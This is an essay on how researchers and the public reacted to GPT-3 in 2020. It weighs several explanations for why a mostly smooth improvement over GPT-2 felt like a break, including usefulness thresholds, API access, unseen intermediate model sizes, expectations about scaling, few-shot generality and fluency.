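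This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that learning from patterns rules out understanding. But it doesn't show that a larger GPT-2 would understand more, because two systems can both learn by prediction and still differ in what they can learn. The blogger who reprinted the unicorn story was unpersuaded for another reason, arguing that only a social being with interests of its own can produce writing that affects human affairs, and that GPT-2 was not an early version of one.

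### A quiet arrival

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had experimented a lot with GPT-2, complained in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that it had appeared with "no blog post, no media blitz" and drawn "remarkably little interest from researchers". Gwern added that the little discussion it did receive was mostly dismissive.

GPT-3's launch was quieter than GPT-2's, for which OpenAI released a long post accompanied by samples and a policy debate, and reporters covered it the same day. But Gwern's claim about lack of interest needs some qualification, because within days people who followed AI closely were arguing about the GPT-3 paper at length. One of them mentioned "the hype that many people including myself may be feeling".

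Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern went further and called nostalgebraist's critique, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, "the consensus" of the time. But when nostalgebraist posted the critique for discussion, many readers voted it down, and the most popular reply disagreed with it. Those readers were unusually interested in powerful AI, so their reaction is poor evidence of what most language researchers thought. Gwern doesn't give much evidence about those researchers either.

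### The case for disappointment

Nostalgebraist's critique is the best record of a well-informed sceptic's first reaction to GPT-3. Nostalgebraist admired GPT-2 and ran a chatbot built on it. In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had arguably been a fundamental advance because it showed how powerful a much larger network of this type could be, but by 2020 everyone knew that. Nostalgebraist thought the models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters had as good a claim to the name "GPT-3" as OpenAI's new one.

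The second complaint was about few-shot learning. When GPT-2 summarised an article after "TL;DR:", the result was impressive because the model had so little preparation, but nobody would have wanted to use the summary. The GPT-3 paper treated benchmark scores as the main result, and nostalgebraist found many of them mediocre. In practical work, nostalgebraist usually got better results by spending a few days preparing labelled examples than by using a model without them.

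The critique also points out a result that the paper hardly discusses. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 made-up words with their definitions and asked it to use each one in a sentence. Told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down very fast, GPT-3 wrote about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "crazy farduddles". Psychologists use similar tests to study how children learn language, and Marcus had focused on this kind of task in criticising GPT-2. By nostalgebraist's count, GPT-3 succeeded with all six words OpenAI tried, but OpenAI didn't run a larger test or compare the smaller models, which was strange for a paper about learning from a prompt.

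### "Now they've confirmed that prediction"

The most direct reply to nostalgebraist accepted most of the facts but questioned why they should be disappointing. According to this reader, the GPT-2 paper had predicted that larger models of the same design would become more impressive and more general, and the GPT-3 paper had confirmed it.

Another reader had known about the models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 but, "deep down", had still expected some hidden catch to stop the progress. GPT-3 raised this reader's confidence from 60% to 90% that language models could keep scaling up. The reader's estimate of the chance of some form of transformative AI within five years rose only from about 20% to 30%.

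The commenter dxu pressed nostalgebraist to say what a model with 175 billion parameters should have been expected to do. In reply, nostalgebraist said it should predict text better, continue the improvement on tasks, and still fall well short of fine-tuned systems. These expectations match the results well, but nostalgebraist stated them after reading the results, and dxu objected that they were so general that they would have fitted many other outcomes too.

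Loss kept falling as predicted with GPT-3, which was informative because there had been a good deal of doubt that it would. Gwern, an enthusiast, had thought that results from Megatron-LM, T5 and Turing-NLG showed the gains beginning to shrink, and OpenAI's own scaling laws were expected to break down at around GPT-3's size. This argument is weaker for few-shot learning, because nobody had predicted in any detail how well it would work.

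Looking back later, nostalgebraist stood by most of the critique. OpenAI's description of few-shot learning as "meta-learning", or learning how to learn, had confused people, and the paper had spent most of its effort matching what BERT could already do. But nostalgebraist withdrew three points:

- The complaint about the name "GPT-3" was "inane" and should not have been mixed in with serious criticism.
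- Calling this about the least interesting such paper one could imagine in 2020 was wrong even as hyperbole. The increase in size was larger than in earlier papers, and it was worth knowing what happened.
- The idea that enlarged models are fundamentally like smaller ones was not an established consensus. nostalgebraist still believed it, but had stated it too confidently.

In the critique, nostalgebraist had also mistakenly assumed that few-shot prompts were a way to study the model and that "obviously" nobody would use them for practical work. OpenAI meant them as a practical technique, and nostalgebraist was surprised when the company began offering GPT-3 as a service two weeks later.

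### Gwern's opposite conclusion

Gwern saw in the same paper a "qualitative leap" that largely didn't show up in the standard benchmarks. Gwern argued that no one would expect GPT-3's jokes or its mostly working programming tutorials from its scores on LAMBADA or the Penn Treebank. Only the few-shot results might have suggested such abilities, and then just to someone who already thought those results were important.

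The essay takes its title from the hypothesis that intelligence needs no clever design, and that simple networks with simple learning methods become intelligent if they are large enough and learn from enough varied experience. GPT-3 was evidence for this because OpenAI had done nothing specifically to make it learn from examples in a prompt. Gwern suggested that a network can most easily start predicting text by memorising, but that with enough data it becomes easier to learn general methods, first for arithmetic and eventually for learning itself. GPT-2 "apparently was too small or shallow" for that last step, or had not trained for long enough.

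Later experiments found that GPT-2 could already do some tasks well when the examples in its prompt were in a good order, so the difference between it and GPT-3 is less clear-cut.

The essay also noted that, by OpenAI's estimates, GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation to train as AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published in 2017. GPT-3 used far more computation than earlier language models, but not far more than the largest AI projects. Gwern put its cost at roughly $5 million and concluded that models with trillions of parameters were affordable. By May 2022 Gwern expected the growth in parameters to pause, because DeepMind had shown that developers should train smaller models on more text.

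### The summer of demonstrations

On 11 June 2020, OpenAI announced an API, a service that let selected users send prompts to GPT-3 and get back its continuations. These users could now try their own tests instead of relying on OpenAI's. By mid-July, social media was full of their results. In one of the most widely shared, the developer Sharif Shameem described a web page in ordinary English, and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. Andrew Mayne's *AI|Writer* simulated letters from famous people, real and fictional.

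Unlike GPT-2's unicorn story, the GPT-3 examples that users posted on social media demonstrated few-shot and zero-shot learning, because users were getting the model to do tasks they had just made up. But users chose which results to post, so a reader who saw ten successes couldn't tell how many failures had been left out.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to lower expectations on 19 July, writing on Twitter that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much". Altman said the model was impressive but had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes. The next day, MIT Technology Review published an article by Will Douglas Heaven with a headline that called GPT-3 both "shockingly good" and "completely mindless".

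Philosophers responded at the end of July in a collection of short essays on the website Daily Nous. David Chalmers, known for work on consciousness, wrote that GPT-3 contained "no major new technology" but was one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced. Shannon Vallor was less impressed. She argued that understanding is a continuing labour and that a single good performance doesn't demonstrate it.

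In August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), also in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not granted their request for access, so a colleague who had it ran their tests. One test described a thirsty person with a cold who had poured a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it, then added, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that the model's fluency hid a poor grasp of the world. Such examples show that GPT-3's knowledge was unreliable, but they were as selective as the demonstrations, so neither shows how often GPT-3 succeeded.

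In December, the GPT-3 paper won one of three best paper awards at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Gwern recalls that by then researchers were "scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". Gwern names none of them and had been on the winning side of the argument, so the recollection is better evidence of how the change felt to an early enthusiast than of what researchers said.

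### What specialists found remarkable

On 14 October 2020, OpenAI, Stanford University and other institutions brought together researchers in fields from computer science to philosophy to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises the meeting without naming the speakers. Two of its four authors had worked at OpenAI, so the account is not independent.

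Participants found it remarkable that GPT-3 could learn fairly novel tasks from examples even though OpenAI had only enlarged the model and its training data. One said the way ability grew with size "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics" because it was so stable and predictable. Several expected much larger models to be even better at few-shot learning.

Participants disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood language. Some thought being mostly right was not enough if a model failed on rare but important cases. Others said language models exploit accidental regularities and have no grasp of causes. One participant thought that enough text might contain natural experiments from which a model could learn causes, as economists do. Another group thought the question mattered less than it seemed, and mentioned someone who won a French Scrabble championship without speaking French.

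The participants were also unsure what GPT-3 could do, because it accepts any text as input and nobody could list all its uses in advance. Some thought OpenAI might have only six to nine months before others reproduced its results.

### Old friend or alien?

Nostalgebraist had the most experience with GPT-2 of those who saw GPT-3 as a larger version of it. Nostalgebraist had used all four sizes of GPT-2 as OpenAI released them, and found the differences much smaller than expected. By then GPT-2 seemed like a familiar character to nostalgebraist, who had not yet seen convincing evidence that GPT-3 was more than "my old, goofy friend with another lovely makeover".

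At the other extreme, one reader of the critique called GPT-3 "the first ever proto-AGI", an early form of artificial general intelligence (a machine that can learn whatever a person can). This reader compared GPT-2 to a toddler with decent English and GPT-3 to a child starting primary school. A participant at the October workshop called GPT-3 "completely alien" and said it was the first system where it was "not a dumb thing" to ask whether it was AGI.

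Chalmers shows that the two views are compatible, since a familiar design can still produce unfamiliar abilities. The more specific disagreement was about how GPT-3 had learned arithmetic. The enthusiastic reader thought it had learned addition from the 50 solved problems in the prompt, which would require a general ability to reason. nostalgebraist thought GPT-3 had more likely learned addition in training. In that case the examples should hardly matter, because the fiftieth sum contains no new information about addition after the first 49.

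The scores on two-digit addition support nostalgebraist's view, because GPT-3 got most sums right with no examples. A better test, which nostalgebraist proposed, is to invent a false arithmetic and see whether the model can learn its rules from examples. In the later experiments with changed labels, which come close to this test, GPT-3 learned to use arbitrary labels but did not reliably adopt reversed ones.

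## Why did a mostly smooth improvement look like a break?

GPT-3 looked like a break mainly because it was good enough at many tasks to be worth using, and because people could soon try it on tasks of their own. Both could happen without a jump in the underlying scores. The surprise was greater for people who had never used a model between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in size, and for those who thought scaling would bring little further improvement. GPT-3's fluent writing explains less of the surprise, because GPT-2 was already famous for writing fluently.

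Some of the evidence comes from people's memories. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former natural language processing researchers about how language models had changed their work. They were looking back almost five years, after ChatGPT had succeeded, so they may remember a sharper break than they noticed at the time.

### Useful above a certain point

A steady rise in accuracy can turn a useless tool into a useful one. Suppose a job has ten steps, and the whole job fails if any step does. If every step has the same chance of success, independently of the others, then

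chance that the job succeeds = (chance that one step succeeds)^10

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all ten succeed | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 80% | 11% | 9.3 |
| 90% | 35% | 2.9 |
| 99% | 90% | 1.1 |

If a job has ten or more independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 90% more than triples the success rate of the whole job. Exact-match scoring has the same effect on long sums because one wrong digit fails the whole answer, although in that case the examiner chose the all-or-nothing rule and could have given partial credit.

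If such thresholds made GPT-3 seem new, people who used both models should remember GPT-2 as useless and GPT-3 as useful. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, for example, told Quanta Magazine that common-sense knowledge from GPT-3 was still noisy but "about two-thirds good", while GPT-2's had been "near zero".

At two-thirds accuracy, though, GPT-3 was not reliable enough to work unsupervised. A model that gets two facts in three right will get ten in a row right less than 2% of the time. Brown and colleagues made a similar point about misuse. If a disinformation bot wrote coherently 99% of the time, someone would still have to catch the other 1%.

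GPT-3 was right often enough for its answers to be worth checking. A user has to read 50 answers on average to find a good one if a model is right 2% of the time, but only one and a half if it is right two-thirds of the time. Businesses started using GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that by March 2021 more than 300 applications ran on the model, which was producing 4.5 billion words a day. Those figures come from the company selling it, and there are no comparable ones for GPT-2.

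Thresholds explain much of the difference users felt between the two models, but not why so many people noticed it in the same few weeks. Tasks need different levels of reliability, so thresholds alone would produce many small breaks at different times.

### Setting your own task

Access explains the timing better. In June, OpenAI (2020) opened a service that let users try almost any task in English and "program" the model by showing it a few examples. Few-shot prompting, which had been a way to test models, was now also how users operated a product.

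The excitement about GPT-3 came in July, weeks after the paper came out in May. OpenAI's published scores did not change in those weeks, and the service ran models from the same GPT-3 family, with speed improvements. Something other than the scores must have changed people's minds, probably the fact that some of them could now type in their own prompts.

A member of Christopher Potts's group at Stanford had early access to GPT-3, and Potts, a linguist, remembers setting out to show the others that it had only memorised the things that impressed them. Potts gave it logic questions, expecting it to fail, but after several attempts had to admit to the group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". Liam Dugan, now a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls amazing people just by bringing them over to a laptop to see it.

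The delay may also have had other causes. The GPT-3 paper is long and OpenAI did little to publicise it, so news of it might have spread slowly anyway. Most of the people who were excited in July also had no access themselves and were looking at other users' results. Access probably mattered less for letting people try the model themselves than for producing examples, which a few hundred users could supply to everyone else. Demand then grew quickly, and OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the service by the time it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft later that year.

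Access let people find out what GPT-3 could do, which explains most of the timing of the reaction but little of its strength. OpenAI had been more open with GPT-2, releasing the full model in November 2019 with no waiting list, but that didn't make the weaker model as impressive.

### The sizes that outsiders missed

Someone who had used GPT-2 and then got access to the full GPT-3 went from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion without trying the sizes in between. If that gap caused the surprise, people who had seen the intermediate sizes should have been less surprised.

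OpenAI did offer smaller GPT-3 models, but it is unclear when it began. In its June 2020 announcement, it mentioned "models" from the GPT-3 family without listing them. By 2021 researchers were publishing experiments on two of the smaller models, Babbage and Curie. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, estimated the models' sizes by running them on tests from the GPT-3 paper and matching their scores to the paper's. An OpenAI list quoted in a forum thread, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, agrees with EleutherAI's estimates for the three models below.

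| Model | Likely parameters | LAMBADA (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 62.4 | 54.5 |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| Davinci (the full GPT-3) | 175 billion | 74.8 | 78.1 |

Babbage is slightly smaller than GPT-2, and Curie is about four times GPT-2's size. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending to a passage, going from Babbage to Curie raised the score by 14 points, while the much larger increase in size from Curie to the full model raised it by fewer than 10. Anyone who tried the three models in order would have seen steady improvement on these tests, but the people posting demonstrations had little reason to use any but the best one.

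Reactions at the time give mixed support to this explanation. Nostalgebraist, who knew every size of GPT-2, saw GPT-3 as more of the same, but a reader who had also followed the intermediate models was surprised. Kalika Bali, a researcher at Microsoft, remembers hearing about GPT-3 early from the company's leadership and feeling as if she were on a rocket "being thrown from Earth to the moon". Microsoft had built its own 17-billion-parameter model, Turing-NLG, though Bali doesn't mention using it.

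The missing model sizes between GPT-2 and GPT-3 probably made the change feel larger than it was. They can't be the main reason it looked like a break, because people who knew about the steps in between were often impressed too.

### The belief that scaling was running out

Smooth improvement can still surprise people who expected it to level off. A month before the GPT-3 paper, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) judged further scaling "not the path forward" in *Experience Grounds Language*, partly because GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG scored within a few points of each other on LAMBADA.

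The scores are that close only when GPT-2 uses a word filter, which the other two models did not use. Without the filter, GPT-2 scored about 15 points below Turing-NLG, so part of the plateau came from an unequal comparison.

Bisk and colleagues argued more broadly that text leaves out some of what a model needs to know. They described five levels of experience a model might learn from: a fixed collection of text, the whole internet, perception, physical action and social life. Language models had reached the second level. To say whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana, they argued, a model needs to know things people rarely write down, such as how each one feels and how hard you can squeeze it.

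GPT-3 did not refute this. Brown and colleagues cited the same paper in their list of GPT-3's limitations and agreed that enlarging models that only predict text would probably hit limits. They noticed that GPT-3 had trouble with questions like whether cheese will melt in the fridge. Bisk and colleagues underestimated how much more scaling would bring in the short run, which is a narrower mistake than the famous quotation suggests.

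Sam Bowman, who checked results submitted to a benchmark leaderboard while working at New York University, told Quanta Magazine that the "background assumption" had been that models of this kind wouldn't get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. He had come to disagree after seeing how many of the winning entries were old or simple ideas on a larger scale. But the companies doing the scaling had little contact with academic language researchers, who regarded them as outsiders. Progress that looked steady inside those companies could therefore look sudden to academics.

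The best figures on researchers' beliefs come from a survey two years later, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree. They analysed answers from 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified.

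| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques, with resources that could exist this century, will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |

The 30-point gap on the first statement was the largest in the survey. Researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues had been won over by scaling. This is direct evidence that people can perceive a bigger change than actually occurred, in this case in their colleagues' opinions. Someone who followed the public debate in 2022 would have concluded that about half the field had come to believe in scaling because of GPT-3 and its successors.

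The survey is weaker evidence about 2020 because it didn't measure what respondents believed before GPT-3, and because the claim they were given was very strong. A researcher could expect large gains from scaling and still doubt that it would solve everything, and 57% of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. The sample also leaned towards people working in the United States (58% of respondents, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association) and Twitter users (37% of respondents had heard about the survey there).

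Gwern had expected the gains to shrink and nostalgebraist had not, so their opposite reactions fit the idea that people are surprised when their expectations are refuted. But organisations were slow to respond. A few months after GPT-3 came out, Gwern complained that no other laboratory had announced even a model the size of Turing-NLG, apart from sparse models, and wondered whether GPT-3 would start an arms race. The answer "Roughly, yes" appears in an editor's note in *The Scaling Hypothesis* from October 2025.

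The fact that some people had wrong expectations about scaling therefore explains who was surprised by GPT-3 better than it explains why GPT-3 mattered. This explanation also doesn't apply to the general public, because most people had no opinion about scaling.

### One model for many tasks

On most benchmarks, GPT-3 was not the best system available. The scores below are for GPT-3 with examples in its prompt and for the best system that researchers had fine-tuned for each test.

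| Test | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (average of eight tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| COPA (choosing a likely cause or effect) | 92.0 | 94.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 76.4 | 91.0 |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | 49.4 | 76.1 |
| StoryCloze (choosing the end of a story) | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 65.4 | 87.2 |
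| DROP (reading that needs counting or sums) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.8 | 79.4 |

COPA, BoolQ and WiC are three of the eight SuperGLUE tasks. GPT-3 leads only on PIQA, where leaked questions may have raised its score. A reader looking for the highest score in each row would see little reason for excitement.

The fine-tuned systems, however, needed training data for each task. Even BERT-Large, which GPT-3 narrowly beat on SuperGLUE, had learned from 125,000 labelled examples. GPT-3 used 32 per task, or 256 in all. In Brown and colleagues' trials, it needed fewer than eight per task to beat BERT-Large.

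Suppose an office has 50 small language tasks, such as sorting complaints or shortening addresses, and a person takes a minute to label one example. Fine-tuning with 2,000 examples per task would require about 1,670 hours of labelling, while prompts with 32 examples per task would require about 27 hours. The office might well accept lower accuracy to save that time, especially on tasks it would otherwise never have automated.

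Some tasks have hardly any training data. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 374 analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam. Each question asks for a pair of words related in the same way as a given pair, such as "audacious" and "boldness". With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 65.2% right, compared with an average of 57% for college applicants. They also showed it one corrected sentence and asked it to correct others. It changed "The patient was died" to "The patient died", but it dropped the word "cheap" from a sentence about renting a house cheap, which changed the meaning.

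If generality caused the impression of a break, people should remember the range of tasks more than the quality of any one result, and several do. Christopher Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on the subjects of recent students' doctoral theses and thought that five years of a student's work could now be reproduced in a month. Callison-Burch calls this a "career-existential crisis". Nazneen Rajani, who now runs an AI company, found GPT-3 unsafe in some ways (its answer to whether women should be allowed to vote was no) but was amazed that three or four lines were enough to teach it a new task. This explanation also implies that people who could easily label their own data would be less impressed, which fits nostalgebraist's reaction.

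The main objection is that generality was not new. GPT-2 also accepted any prompt, and the language decathlon had trained one network on ten tasks in 2018. But GPT-2 did most tasks too badly to be useful, and the decathlon network needed labelled data. In 2020 people noticed a model that could do many tasks passably without such data, so this explanation depends on thresholds of usefulness. Generality and those thresholds together account for more of the reaction than anything else. They also explain why benchmark tables conveyed so little of what people were reacting to, since a table ranks systems on tasks for which someone has already collected data.

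### Text that passed for human

GPT-3 also wrote well, and people tend to credit a fluent speaker with intelligence. Brown and colleagues tested whether its writing could pass for a person's by asking people to tell its news articles from real ones.

The researchers took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the website newser.com and had models of all eight sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. They included three earlier news articles in the prompt because, without them, GPT-3 often treated the opening of a story as a tweet and wrote replies to it. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. The researchers excluded "I don't know" answers when they calculated accuracy. A program selected and formatted the texts, so nobody could pick the best ones.

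To check that readers were paying attention, the experiment included another group who judged articles from a deliberately bad model, which had 160 million parameters, no example articles and extra randomness. This group was right 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The last column below is an estimate that does not come from the paper. It assumes that a reader recognises some articles with certainty and guesses the rest, so that

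share recognised = 2 × accuracy − 1

| Model | Readers' accuracy | Estimated share recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% | 72% |
| 125M | 76% | 52% |
| 350M | 61% | 22% |
| 760M | 68% | 36% |
| 1.3B | 62% | 24% |
| 2.7B | 62% | 24% |
| 6.7B | 60% | 20% |
| 13B | 55% | 10% |
| 175B | 52% | 4% |

Most of the fall in accuracy came early, with a drop of 15 points between the two smallest models and only 3 between the two largest. The rise at 760 million parameters may be partly chance, since each model's margin of error is about 3 or 4 points. There is no sign of a sudden gain in fluency at GPT-3's full size, although accuracy was so close to guessing that it could hardly have fallen further.

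The result can still feel like a break. Readers' accuracy at spotting machine-written articles fell by just 10 points, from 62% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2, to 52% for GPT-3, with 175 billion. But after discounting lucky guesses, the share of articles they recognised fell from about a quarter to almost nothing. The margin of error for GPT-3 includes 50%, so its readers may have been only guessing. Readers did no better on GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, again scoring 52%, compared with 88% for the deliberately bad model.

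Short news stories are an easy case for a language model. Brown and colleagues admit that in longer texts GPT-3 repeated itself, lost coherence and sometimes contradicted itself. Readers' ability to recognize GPT-3's news stories also varied by article. They were right only 12% of the time about a story on a split in the United Methodist Church, but 61% of the time about one in which Joaquin Phoenix discusses a tuxedo.

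Fluency was probably not the main cause of the excitement, because the excitement should then have peaked with the first model that wrote convincingly. GPT-2 had made headlines for its writing, while the most striking GPT-3 demonstrations in July 2020 were of tasks, such as writing code from a description. But fluency does help explain why GPT-3 affected people more than BERT had. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student and later the first author of the 2022 survey, told Quanta Magazine that GPT-3 was "something more visceral" because it produced language. He compared this to the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to see a mind in a program that talks, named after a 1960s chatbot.

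### Does a change in use count as a break?

The best case for calling GPT-3 a qualitative break is based on what people could do with it. A model can improve steadily but have no practical use for a task until it performs well enough. Before GPT-3, a person with an unusual language task generally needed a labelled dataset and someone who could train a model on it. Afterwards, a paragraph of instructions and examples was often enough for a usable first attempt. On this view, Callison-Burch was right to feel that a career had changed, even if every scaling curve was a straight line.

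The best argument against a real break is that tasks have different accuracy thresholds. Suppose there are 100 jobs. The easiest needs a model that is 1% accurate, the next 2%, and so on up to 100%. A model that improves from 40% to 60% makes 20 more jobs possible. Each job becomes possible suddenly, but the total rises as smoothly as the accuracy. "Break" would then describe when a particular observer's job became possible, and different observers would date it differently.

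Researchers place the break at different times. Michael calls BERT, from 2018, "a phase transition in the field". For Callison-Burch, the shock came with GPT-3 in 2020. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI remembers that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared "in a day" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Three breaks in about four years look a lot like fast, continuous progress that different people noticed at different points. At the October 2020 workshop that Tamkin and colleagues describe, some participants similarly argued that people acquire understanding by degrees. One quoted a physicist who claimed to have understood thermodynamics only when teaching it for the third time.

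The argument against a break is convincing about the model itself, since nothing special happened at 175 billion parameters for most tasks. It is less convincing about how people worked, because many uses became practical at about the same time. Thousands of tasks stopped needing a labelled dataset at once, and OpenAI opened its service on a single day. That was a break in the ordinary sense of the word, even though the rate at which models were improving did not change abruptly.

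A scaling curve can roughly predict how accurate the next model will be. Predicting whether that model will feel like another break also requires knowing how many jobs need only slightly more accuracy than current models have, which benchmarks don't measure.
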